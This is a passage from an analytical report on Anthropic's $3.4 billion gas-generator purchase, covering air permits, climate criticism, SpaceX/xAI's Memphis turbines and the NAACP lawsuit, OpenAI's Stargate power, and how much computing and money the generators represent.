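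If all 1.7 gigawatts were on one site, that site would almost certainly count as a major source of air pollution. To stay under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year while producing 11.9 million megawatt-hours, the generators could emit no more than about 0.04 pounds per megawatt-hour. Gas engines normally emit more than this, even with catalysts to clean the exhaust. Spreading the generators across several campuses might qualify some of them for the simpler permit.

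Permits also limit how freely Anthropic can move the machines. An air permit generally covers particular equipment at a particular place, so Anthropic can't simply send a generator to whichever building is ready first. It could apply for permits at several sites in advance, but that means paying for applications it may never use. Running generators before the permit arrives risks a legal dispute like the one over the turbines in Memphis.

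Opposition has already started. The day after the Financial Times report, the campaign group Climate Power published *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026), which uses the group's own tracker to say that Anthropic has a larger air pollution footprint than xAI and SpaceX. Few if any of the OnePWR generators can have been running by then, so if the tracker includes them, its figures include pollution that hasn't happened yet. How much the generators emit will depend on their permits and on how often they run. But the article may well influence the hearings where residents comment on those permits.

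### The climate objection

Climate critics object mainly to Anthropic choosing gas at all. The 5.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the calculation is close to the 5.9 million tonnes that Better Data Center Project gives for Meta's purchased power, before any credit for renewable energy. The 5.4 million figure leaves out methane that leaks from wells and pipelines. The generators would emit about 30 percent more per megawatt-hour than the US grid average.

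Better Data Center Project estimates that the whole company's emissions will be between 17 and 38 million tonnes in 2028, with a middle estimate of 32 million. It expects gas to supply about 87 percent of Anthropic's US power and coal another 11 percent. These shares depend heavily on the group's assumption that fossil fuel plants will meet all new demand on the grid, which it makes because Anthropic has made no direct commitments to renewable energy in the United States. The assumption is reasonable for estimating what a new data center adds to emissions.

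However, the group compares the result with figures for Google, Microsoft and Meta that are based on the grid's average power mix. The method it used for Anthropic would presumably give a higher total for those companies too. The group also says that Anthropic could exceed the three companies' combined emissions, which are about 33 million tonnes. Only the upper part of its range for Anthropic exceeds that total, and its middle estimate is slightly below it.

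Several journalists have focused on how little Anthropic says about the climate effects of its gas use. Worland writes in TIME that the company is relying on gas for its expansion but "isn't talking much about the climate implications". Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026) points out that even ExxonMobil has voluntarily published sustainability reports for years. Yoder's *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels* (2026), in the environmental magazine Grist, asks why a company that claims to develop AI safely leaves out its own effect on the climate.

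The cover of Anthropic's registration statement says that the company exists for the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That stated purpose doesn't mention the climate. But as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct, and the neighbors of a gas plant could reasonably say that this includes them.

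Anthropic treats the criticism as a business risk. *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that the filing lists a backlash over environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues among its concerns. Investors also raised ESG risks in the days before the listing, according to *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* (Johnson, 2026).

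Future climate policy is also a risk, because a 20-year contract signed in 2026 will last through five presidential elections. The United States has no national carbon price, but one of $50 a tonne would add about $270 million a year to Anthropic's costs for the generators, equivalent to a rise of about $2.65 in the price of gas. Anthropic could afford that too, but it couldn't hedge it on the futures market.

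Anthropic has said it is working to "broaden our energy mix" with geothermal, wind, solar and newer technologies, according to Better Data Center Project, but the only renewable commitments the group could find were in Norway and Canada. Latitude Media reports that Anthropic warns in the filing that clean energy may cost more, or may not be available in the quantities or at the time it needs. Anthropic makes a firmer promise in *Covering electricity price increases*, but it concerns consumers' bills rather than emissions.

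In June, Anthropic also joined Frontier, a group of companies that pay to remove carbon dioxide from the air (Johnson, 2026, *Frontier Climate adds Anthropic to buyers group, makes new financing pledge*). The group announced $915 million in new commitments at the same time. Carbon removal often costs several hundred dollars a tonne. At $300 a tonne, the whole $915 million would remove about 3 million tonnes, a little over half of what the generators would emit in one year.

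## How SpaceX and OpenAI approach gas power

Two of Anthropic's main rivals turned to gas before it did. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, powers its own data centers in the Memphis area with turbines it buys. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mostly leaves the generators to the companies that develop its sites. Anthropic rents a large amount of computing capacity from SpaceX, so it already depends on SpaceX's turbines.

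### SpaceX's $2.8 billion of turbines

SpaceX disclosed its turbine purchases on May 20, 2026, in the registration statement for its own IPO. The Decoder reports that the company planned to buy $2.8 billion of turbines over three years, including $2 billion of mobile units. That total combines two agreements. According to the AI news site traeai, SpaceX agreed in March to buy $805 million of turbines through 2029, then made the $2 billion deal the following month. Gizmodo dates the larger deal to April 30 and says it also covers related equipment. SpaceX named neither seller, and the larger deal was still pending when it filed.

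These figures support the Financial Times's description of Anthropic's deal as the biggest known single purchase of power equipment by an AI company. Anthropic's $3.4 billion is 70 percent more than SpaceX's larger agreement and about 21 percent more than SpaceX's two agreements combined. Google paid more for Intersect, but it was buying a whole company. However, SpaceX published its figures only when it went public, and other AI companies may have made large purchases without announcing them.

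Anthropic's order may not be the largest in capacity. Press accounts of SpaceX's filing don't state how many megawatts it covers, but if SpaceX paid less than about $1,650 per kilowatt, its $2.8 billion would buy more than Anthropic's 1.7 gigawatts. That is quite possible, since Anthropic's price of $2,000 per kilowatt includes some installation work.

| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $3.4 billion in one deal | About $2.8 billion in two agreements |
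| Equipment | Large gas-fired generators | Gas turbines, mostly mobile units by value |
| Seller | OnePWR, which had ordered from Caterpillar | Two unnamed companies |
| Delivery | In stages until about late 2028 | Through 2029 for the smaller order |
| Data centers | Mostly rented | SpaceX's own |
| Source of the figures | A bank's notice and a newspaper report | SpaceX's registration statement |

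SpaceX was more open about the price but less open about the supplier. It told investors about the turbines in a document for which it is legally responsible. Anthropic's filing discussed gas power only in general, so its investors had to rely on the press to connect the company with the OnePWR order.

### How the turbines got Colossus running

xAI calls its Memphis data centers Colossus. It opened the first one in 2024 in a former appliance factory and had about 100,000 AI chips running within roughly four months. The local utility couldn't supply nearly enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers.

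Mobile turbines arrive largely assembled. The operator connects them to a gas line and the site's electrical system, and can move them when they are no longer needed. According to Miller (2026), in *SpaceX's $2.8 Billion Bet on Natural Gas for AI Data Centers*, they appealed to xAI mainly because they avoided the wait for a grid connection. In effect, they served as bridge power. After the utility connected the first Colossus to a larger supply in 2025, xAI removed some of the turbines and obtained a county permit for 15 others.

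The company repeated the approach on a larger scale at Colossus 2, which is also in Memphis, though most of its turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI had 18 turbines there in the summer of 2025 and 57 by June 2026, according to court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). According to the lawsuit over the site, 27 of them have a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, or about 18 megawatts each. If the others are similar, xAI installed about a gigawatt in roughly a year. Anthropic expects to wait up to two years for its 1.7 gigawatts of generators, and will then have to install them.

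xAI didn't do this only by buying equipment. In 2025, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a Houston company that rents out turbines, formed a joint venture with xAI to supply power in the Memphis area. Renting and sharing ownership got xAI started, and the purchases in the IPO filing came later. Anthropic's dealings with OnePWR went almost the other way.

### The permit dispute in Mississippi

xAI also saved time at Southaven by running turbines without air permits. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that it didn't need them, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The regulator considered the turbines mobile because each one sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The exemption allowed xAI to generate electricity when it might otherwise have been waiting for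 a permit.

The civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026, arguing that the companies had built a power plant and should have obtained permits first. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the case concerns the Clean Air Act's permit programs for large new sources of pollution. In May, the NAACP asked the judge to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls, as described in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). The organization said in that request that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, a size that makes the turbines hard to regard as vehicles even if they arrived on wheels.

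The NAACP says that the 27 turbines in its complaint could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the 250-ton threshold for a major source. Earthjustice, the environmental law group representing the NAACP, adds in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that they could release up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, and that the nearest homes are half a mile away. The emissions figures are the plaintiffs' estimates, not measurements, but permit requirements depend on potential emissions.

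xAI's best argument is that it followed the regulator's advice. A company that asks the responsible agency whether it needs a permit, and hears that it doesn't, has some reason to feel badly treated when a court disagrees. The company also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue and that lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional, because enforcing federal law is the government's job.

Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June. The department told the court that the lawsuit threatened "American national, economic, and energy security", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. In October, xAI told a federal appeals court that the US military was using Grok, xAI's AI model, to choose targets in an ongoing conflict.

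This argument is weaker than it sounds, because xAI doesn't use all of its computing for Grok. SpaceX told investors that renting capacity to Anthropic let it earn money from computing it wasn't using. A court could therefore reduce the power at Colossus without affecting the military, depending on how SpaceX divided the remaining power.

Judge Debra Brown has mostly sided with the NAACP so far. On October 19 her court refused a Justice Department request to end the case. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that four days later the department filed a new complaint, asking the court to declare that the lawsuit couldn't continue over the government's objection. On October 30 Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality plan, that the NAACP may sue, and that citizen lawsuits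 are constitutional. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position, but said the court didn't have to follow it.

Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the decision doesn't settle whether xAI broke the law. But the decision rejects xAI's main reason for not having permits, so the company is now in a much worse position. In late November, the decision was still the latest ruling on Earthjustice's page about the case.

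The Decoder writes that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has found xAI in violation of federal law. Earthjustice has every reason to publicize such a finding, but it says on its case page only that the EPA ruled that turbines like these need permits, so it is safer to treat the violation as unproven.

The permit problem may also shrink over time. After a public hearing in February, Mississippi regulators approved permits for turbines at the site, according to The Law Reporters' *NAACP Sues Musk's xAI, Alleging Illegal Operation of Gas Turbines in Mississippi*. The permits were presumably for the permanent plant, since the NAACP still describes the trailer-mounted turbines as unpermitted. Once the permanent turbines are running, xAI will need the trailer-mounted ones less.

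Fines alone probably won't change SpaceX's behavior. The NAACP wants up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year for a single continuous violation. Even if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, a year of fines would total about $1.2 billion. Anthropic alone will soon pay SpaceX that much every 12 days. An order to switch off the turbines would be far more serious, and SpaceX warned in its IPO filing that injunctions or revoked permits could hurt its AI business.

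Brown's ruling interpreted Mississippi's rules, so other states don't have to follow it. But developers who hoped to have trailer-mounted generators treated as mobile now have a good reason to apply for permits. Anthropic shouldn't expect to match xAI's speed at Southaven, which came partly from an exemption that a court has now rejected.

### Anthropic as SpaceX's tenant

Anthropic announced on May 6, 2026 that it would rent all of the computing capacity at the first Colossus data center, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. It soon added capacity at Colossus 2. Verdict cites a post by Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who runs its computing, for news of the expansion. The contract has since grown to several times its original size.

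| Date in 2026 | Source of the terms | Anthropic's payments | Right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | SpaceX's registration statement | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total | 90 days' notice |
| June 12 | SpaceX's final prospectus | The same monthly price, for about 325,000 chips | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| September 30 | Anthropic documents seen by Reuters | Up to $84.5 billion | 90 days' notice |
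| October 26 | Anthropic's registration statement | Up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month from December | 90 days' notice after January or March 2027 |

The May terms are from SpaceX's filing, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The total is from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The September figure is from 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which summarizes the Reuters report. The June and October terms are from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), which compares the two companies' filings.

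Anthropic will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month in rent, which adds up to the price of the OnePWR generators about every 33 days. The rent covers chips and buildings as well as electricity, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they give an idea of how small the generator purchase is beside Anthropic's reliance on a single competitor.

Anthropic has no published role in supplying power to either Colossus site. SpaceX arranges the gas and grid connections, and Anthropic pays for computing. The filings don't specify how much of Anthropic's computing runs on gas. The first Colossus draws power from the grid and from turbines. It had its own dispute over unpermitted turbines, which residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood in south Memphis, opposed.

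Anthropic's dependence on the Southaven turbines has probably increased since then. In June, about 105,000 of its 325,000 chips were presumably at Colossus 2, because Anthropic had already rented all of the first site. The monthly price is now two and a half times what it was in June. Some of the increase could reflect newer chips or higher rates, but any new capacity is most likely at Colossus 2, since the first site is full.

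If Brown ordered xAI to stop the Southaven turbines, SpaceX might have to decide whether the remaining electricity went to Grok or to SpaceX's tenants. Anthropic isn't a party to the lawsuit and couldn't do much about the outcome. It could cancel its agreement, but only with notice, and it would have to find hundreds of megawatts of computing elsewhere.

Either SpaceX or Anthropic can give notice to end the arrangement, starting in January 2027 under one agreement and in March under the other. Anthropic could therefore lose the first block of capacity by early April and the second by the end of May that year. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

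SpaceX also relied on the 90-day clause when the Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether it should publish the contracts. It replied that its business didn't depend substantially on Anthropic, because it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. That may have been true, but it isn't reassuring for Anthropic, which can't replace a large data center in three months when it needs two to four years to get new generators.

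SpaceX has a strong reason not to use the clause, though. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic. But Musk wants more than a million chips running at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网, and if Grok ever needs all of them, Anthropic's rent may matter less to him.

Anthropic may also want to leave. It said in its filing that it plans to replace expensive short-term computing with its own dedicated capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) assumes that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first. This seems reasonable because Anthropic's $5 billion bill for short-term computing in the third quarter is close to what SpaceX earned from its largest customer, though neither company has confirmed that the two figures refer to the same payments.

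The OnePWR generators could help with such a move, since they should arrive during the period when the SpaceX agreements can end. But much of Anthropic's future capacity is uncertain. About $213.8 billion of its commitments either depend on conditions, such as a partner finding financing, or can be terminated, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. SpaceX could therefore withdraw its capacity well before Anthropic had a replacement. For 2027 at least, SpaceX likely has more influence over Anthropic's computing than any electric utility.

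### OpenAI and the Stargate sites

OpenAI builds most of its dedicated capacity through Stargate, a program it announced with Oracle, SoftBank and other partners in January 2025. The developer Crusoe built the first large site, a campus in Abilene, Texas. Oracle rents the buildings and sells the computing capacity to OpenAI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged during a press visit to Abilene in September 2025 that OpenAI was burning gas to run the data center, but said he hoped Stargate would rely on many other power sources in the long run. This fits his investments in the nuclear companies Oklo and Helion. But he gave no date, so the statement doesn't commit OpenAI to replacing any particular gas plant.

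In its formal statements, OpenAI has focused more on the amount of power than on the fuel. In October 2025 it urged the White House to help the country add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year. In January 2026 it promised to pay its own way on energy so that its data centers wouldn't raise local electricity prices, a promise a developer could meet just as easily with a gas plant as with a solar farm.

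Texas regulators approved a gas plant of about 360 megawatts at the Abilene campus, which the project's partners described as backup for the grid. The plant couldn't supply the whole campus, since the first eight buildings need about 1.2 gigawatts. Gas also generates a large share of the electricity on the Texas grid, so Altman's remark about burning gas would be fair even when the on-site turbines were idle.

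The grid has limited how far Abilene can grow. Vaughan reported in The Information's *The ‘Bragawatt’ Data Center Era Brings Reality Checks* in late 2025 that Oracle's Larry Ellison had spoken of up to 20 buildings there, but that the grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready. An OpenAI manager told Vaughan that transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own.

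Crusoe developed the Abilene gas plant as part of the campus, so Crusoe or its financing partners presumably own the turbines. OpenAI buys computing from Oracle, which rents its buildings from Crusoe. If a turbine fails, OpenAI has to rely on its contract with Oracle rather than send its own engineers.

OpenAI depends much more on gas at some of its newer sites. SemiAnalysis describes the Texas campus as having more than five hundred piston engines, far more than any operator would normally install just for backup. The developers of another Stargate site in New Mexico applied in 2025 for permits to build gas-fired power systems that would run separately from the public grid.

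Oracle also gets gas power from an outside supplier. VoltaGrid, which has the 7.5-gigawatt backlog, announced in October 2025 that it would provide 2.3 gigawatts for Oracle's AI data centers. This is more capacity than Anthropic bought, but it wouldn't count as a purchase by an AI company, because VoltaGrid supplies the generators and Oracle pays for the power. Anthropic originally planned a similar arrangement with OnePWR, but VoltaGrid was evidently better able than OnePWR to pay for its equipment.

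OpenAI can also use gas power without generators on site. Vaughan reports that an OpenAI project and a Microsoft project in Wisconsin could require the main utility there to expand its capacity from 5.3 gigawatts to about 11. The utility is planning new gas plants, which it would own. It would need state approval to recover their cost from customers, and OpenAI would be one of the largest.

### What ownership has given each company

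SpaceX has the most direct control of the three companies. It owns its data centers, is buying its own turbines, and can decide whether computing capacity goes to Grok or to a tenant. This control helped it start Colossus 2 very quickly. But owning turbines hasn't made its power supply secure, because a judge could still order it to switch them off.

OpenAI gets a lot of gas power without buying generators, and its experience at Abilene shows that a company doesn't have to own generators to get power early. Other companies pay for the equipment and deal with the regulators. In exchange, OpenAI gives up the right to move or resell the machines and depends on Oracle and several developers to deliver on time.

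Anthropic will own generators while it rents most of its buildings and, for now, a lot of computing capacity from SpaceX. The purchase gives Anthropic more control over future sites than OpenAI has at Abilene, but no control over the turbines that power the capacity it rents in Memphis. Those turbines matter more to its customers in early 2027 than generators it hasn't installed yet.

xAI is the only one of the three to call its gas turbines temporary in court, but this refers to the machines rather than the fuel. Mississippi allowed the trailer-mounted turbines to run until xAI had built permanent ones, according to *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*, and the permanent ones also burn gas. The Next Web argues that SpaceX's new turbine orders are not a temporary measure either. That is convincing for the $805 million agreement, which runs through 2029, though SpaceX could move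 or sell the mobile units much sooner.

Altman has come closer to describing gas as a temporary power source for OpenAI. The developers who build gas plants for its sites may see this differently, because they need many years of payments to recover their costs. If any of Anthropic's 20-year contracts are for gas plants, it will still be paying for them in the 2040s, even if it has sold all the OnePWR generators by then.

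## How much computing 1.7 gigawatts can support

The OnePWR generators could run about one gigawatt of AI chips, or several hundred thousand chips, after Anthropic sets aside spare machines and power for cooling. Anthropic has contracts for about 15 gigawatts of computing, so the order covers only a small part of its planned growth. The purchase matters more if it prevents a delay, because the chips cost roughly ten times as much as the generators that would run them.

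### From generators to chips

Neither Anthropic nor OnePWR has said how many of the generators will be spares. For a site without a grid connection, 20% is a reasonable guess, and it would leave 1.36 gigawatts. The share could be closer to 10% if the machines are piston engines on one large campus, where losing one of 170 has little effect, or closer to 30% if Anthropic divides them among many sites that each need their own spares.

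Cooling and power conversion use up more of the power. The developer Hut 8 is building a campus near Baton Rouge, Louisiana, that will run Anthropic's computing from the second quarter of 2027. According to Parekh, it will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable computing, so about 74 percent of the power reaches the computing equipment. At that ratio, 1.36 gigawatts of generation supports 1.01 gigawatts of equipment. Louisiana is hot, so a site in a cooler state might get a larger share of its power to the equipment.

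The last step is to divide by the power each chip needs. The first Colossus data center runs about 220,000 Nvidia chips on 300 megawatts, or about 1.36 kilowatts per chip. That figure includes each chip's share of the other hardware in the building, such as memory and network switches.

Newer chips need more power. Forkast reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips should come online in late 2027 at the Nscale campus in West Virginia. The table uses an assumed 3 kilowatts per chip for this generation, a little more than twice the Colossus figure. Equipment makers are preparing for much higher power use. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes an Nvidia design that could supply 500 kilowatts to one server rack, ten times the figure for the 50-kilowatt rack it uses for comparison.

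| | Many spares | Middle case | Few spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of generators in reserve | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Power for the whole site | 1.19 GW | 1.36 GW | 1.53 GW |
| Power for computing equipment | 0.88 GW | 1.01 GW | 1.14 GW |
| Chips at 1.36 kilowatts each | 650,000 | 740,000 | 830,000 |
| Chips at 3 kilowatts each | 290,000 | 340,000 | 380,000 |

The counts for the older chips may be too low, because the 300-megawatt figure for Colossus may already include cooling. If it does, the table subtracts cooling twice, and the middle case should be about a million chips.

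A smaller number of newer chips can still do more computing, because each generation does more work per watt. Gigawatts are therefore a better measure than chip counts for comparing the generators with the rest of Anthropic's plans.

### Anthropic's contracted gigawatts

Anthropic and its suppliers have announced most of their large deals in gigawatts:

| Supplier | Announced | Capacity | Timing |
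|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2025 | About 1 GW | During 2026 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | November 2025 | Up to 1 GW | No date found |
| Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | About 3.5 GW | From 2027 |
| Amazon | April 2026 | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| SpaceX, first Colossus only | May 2026 | More than 0.3 GW | Already running |
| AMD | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | First gigawatt from early to mid-2027 |
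| Fluidstack, five sites | Financed by August 2026 | 1.43 GW | One site due in the second quarter of 2027 |
| Nscale | 2026 | 0.46 GW | Chips due in late 2027 |

The Amazon figures come from Anthropic and the AMD figures from AMD (2026). In its April announcement about Google and Broadcom, Anthropic (2026) promised only "multiple gigawatts". CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes the more precise figure of 3.5 gigawatts from a Broadcom securities filing. Tom's Hardware reports that the 3.5 gigawatts are in addition to the gigawatt from the October deal.

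The rows add up to about 14.7 gigawatts, close to the 15 gigawatts that Better Data Center Project cites from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. The match is partly luck, because some rows overlap and others are incomplete.

The clearest overlap is between Google's chips and Fluidstack's buildings. Epoch AI describes separate loans for more than a gigawatt of TPUs (Google's own AI chips) and for the five Fluidstack data centers that will house them. Including both the chips and the buildings in the total counts the same computing twice. AMD's chips could also be counted twice if they go into buildings that another row already covers. The two companies hadn't chosen data centers for those chips when they announced the deal.

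The amounts Amazon, Microsoft and AMD promised are also upper limits, and Broadcom told investors that Anthropic's use of the 3.5 gigawatts depends on its "continued commercial success".

But the table leaves out Colossus 2, TeraWulf's 401 megawatts in Kentucky and several deals with a published price but no published capacity. These deals include $9 billion with Riot Platforms and $10 billion with Volta Infra, then seven months old. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found another $11.6 billion commitment in the filings of the cloud company Akamai, which Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name.

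It is hard to tell how much of the 15 gigawatts is already running. Parekh cites a projection by the newsletter Measured AI that Anthropic's capacity will grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 gigawatts in 2026 and 9.5 gigawatts in 2027, which would put a third of the total in operation by the end of 2026. The announcements account for less, with Amazon's first gigawatt, Google's first gigawatt and the first Colossus coming to about 2.3 gigawatts, or 15 percent. Colossus 2 and Microsoft must add to that, so the true share is probably between 15 percent and a third.

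The OnePWR generators' nameplate capacity equals 11 percent of the 15 gigawatts, but they can't all run at once. The comparable figure is 1.36 gigawatts, or 9 percent, if the 15 gigawatts refers to power for whole sites, and 1.01 gigawatts, or just under 7 percent, if it refers to computing equipment alone.

Measured AI expects Anthropic to gain about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity over 2027 and 2028, which cover most of the generators' delivery period. At that pace, Anthropic would add as much capacity about every three months as all the generators could power. The generators probably won't raise the total, because they will most likely power computing that Anthropic has already contracted for, but they could help some of it start sooner.

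Better Data Center Project estimates that about 2.5 gigawatts of Anthropic's contracted power will come from on-site gas, and the OnePWR order equals about two thirds of that. The group could link only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of the contracted computing to specific sites, so at least 5.4 gigawatts has no known location. Some of that computing may still need power, which the generators could provide.

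### Committed spending

The generators are an even smaller share of Anthropic's planned spending, because its commitments also cover chips and buildings and run for about 20 years.

| Anthropic's spending | Amount | $3.4 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All commitments, through 2045 | $900.9 billion | 0.4% |
| Commitments through 2030 | $451.6 billion | 0.8% |
| Commitments due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $70.7 billion | 4.8% |
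| Computing and infrastructure expense, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | 34% |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the commitments from the second amended registration statement. The 4.8 percent figure is correct only if Anthropic pays the full price of the generators within those 12 months, but it may have paid some at signing and may owe the rest as the machines arrive. The third-quarter figure gives a better sense of scale because it means Anthropic spends about the price of the generators on computing every month.

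Anthropic left the total for its contracts blank in its October filing. In the first amendment, on November 2, it reported a total of $895.4 billion for contracts signed "as of and after September 30", according to Rijo. Eight days later the total was $5.5 billion higher. EconoTimes reports both totals but does not explain the increase. The most likely explanation is new or revised contracts, because Anthropic's commitment to Google alone had risen by $6.8 billion in the week before the first amendment.

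Other published totals are much lower because they are incomplete. Forlini got $542 billion to $567 billion by adding two figures from the original filing: $417 billion of computing deals and $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031. Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap and can't just be added together. It also reports that minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and that leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion.

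Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion (24 percent) is conditional or can be terminated, so some of the money may never be spent. Some of the conditions concern a supplier's facilities or regulatory approvals, and others concern its financing. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the cloud company Lambda must secure a building lease or lose $34.9 billion of its agreement with Anthropic. The firm also cites Nscale, which has promised only its "best efforts" to raise money, and the AMD deal, which depends partly on agreeing prices and financing.

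The near-term commitments are firmer, since only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion listed in the first amendment for the next 12 months is conditional or can be terminated. Anthropic's growth in 2027 therefore depends mostly on whether suppliers deliver on time. Later in the decade, it also depends on whether suppliers can borrow.

Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" lending to companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. He isn't neutral, because his company competes with those suppliers for Anthropic's business. Epoch AI found in August that investors had lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's buildout, and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. But Google or Broadcom had promised to cover some of the losses on most of those loans. A young company without such a backer could find it much harder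 to borrow, and generators won't help Anthropic at a site where its partner can't pay for the building.

### What a delay would cost

By these measures, the purchase is too small to change Anthropic's growth much. The best argument for its importance is that a lack of power can delay the use of equipment worth far more than the generators. Epoch AI reports that lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy a little over a gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic, about ten times the price of generators that could run roughly as many TPUs. Forkast puts AI hardware at $47 billion of the Nscale campus's $71 billion total.

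Spread evenly over the five-year lease, $34.5 billion is $575 million a month before interest. If all of the chips sat in finished buildings without electricity, Anthropic would spend about as much on them in six months as it paid for the generators.

Such a long wait for so many chips is unlikely. The lenders are releasing the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so Anthropic could probably postpone some deliveries if it knew that a site would be late. Its cloud contracts also give it some protection. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. If Amazon can't get electricity for a building, it has to wait for its money. Anthropic is more exposed to delays at its dedicated data centers, where it leases the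 chips itself.

Anthropic would also lose sales. Parekh's estimate of a $1.3 billion monthly gain from opening early covers the Louisiana campus alone. Scaled up to the 1.01 gigawatts that the OnePWR generators could support, the gain would be about $5.4 billion a month, rather than the roughly $140 million that results from treating his estimate as a figure for Anthropic's whole fleet.

But $5.4 billion is too high because it is based on Anthropic using every chip to serve paying customers and none to train new models. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. If its capacity averaged 3 to 5 gigawatts, each gigawatt brought in about $1.1 billion to $1.9 billion a month. Even at the low end, a gigawatt would bring in the price of the generators in about three months, though this is revenue rather than profit.

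Anthropic's third-quarter spending shows more directly what a shortage costs. The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, about half of its computing and infrastructure expense for the quarter. Anthropic said in the first amendment that this capacity "costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. It spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

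Anthropic doesn't give the size of the premium, but two of its contracts allow a rough estimate:

- In June, Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips. At 1.36 kilowatts each, that is about $2.8 billion a month for a gigawatt.
- The $45 billion Nscale contract works out at about $1.4 billion a month for a gigawatt.

Short-term computing therefore costs roughly twice as much as long-term computing. If these prices are typical, about $2.6 billion of the $5.0 billion was a premium for not having enough long-term capacity ready. The comparison is imperfect because the chips differ and the Nscale figure may include power for cooling. But Nscale's chips will be newer and do more work per watt, so the real premium could be larger.

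At those prices, replacing a full gigawatt of delayed capacity with short-term computing would cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion extra a month. A smaller delay is more realistic. If one site with 200 megawatts of computing opened six months late, the extra cost would be about $1.8 billion, just over half the price of the generator order.

These savings are real only if a shortage of electricity, rather than of chips or buildings, is delaying the site. Anthropic would also have to find spare computing capacity to rent, which may not be possible when several AI companies are short of it.

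Electricity is likely to remain scarce, though. The research firm BloombergNEF expects US data center demand to rise from 56.1 gigawatts to 194 gigawatts by 2035, and it forecasts a 19-gigawatt shortfall in generating capacity even with on-site gas, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. Parekh cites the energy analyst Hans Royal's estimate that the most advanced AI companies could pay $12,791 per megawatt-hour, about 250 times a typical wholesale price, and still earn a return.

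The generators would pay for themselves if they kept one 200-megawatt site from opening a year late. That is quite plausible, given how long new equipment takes to arrive. But 200 megawatts is a little over 1 percent of the computing Anthropic has contracted for, so the purchase could be well worth its price and still make very little difference to the company's growth.

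## Whether the generators free Anthropic from the grid

Generators can make a running data center independent of the public grid only if it never connects. Most developers who install their own gas plants still want a grid connection later. Anthropic hasn't said how it will use the OnePWR machines, and a running site's autonomy would depend largely on that choice.

### Four ways to use the same generators

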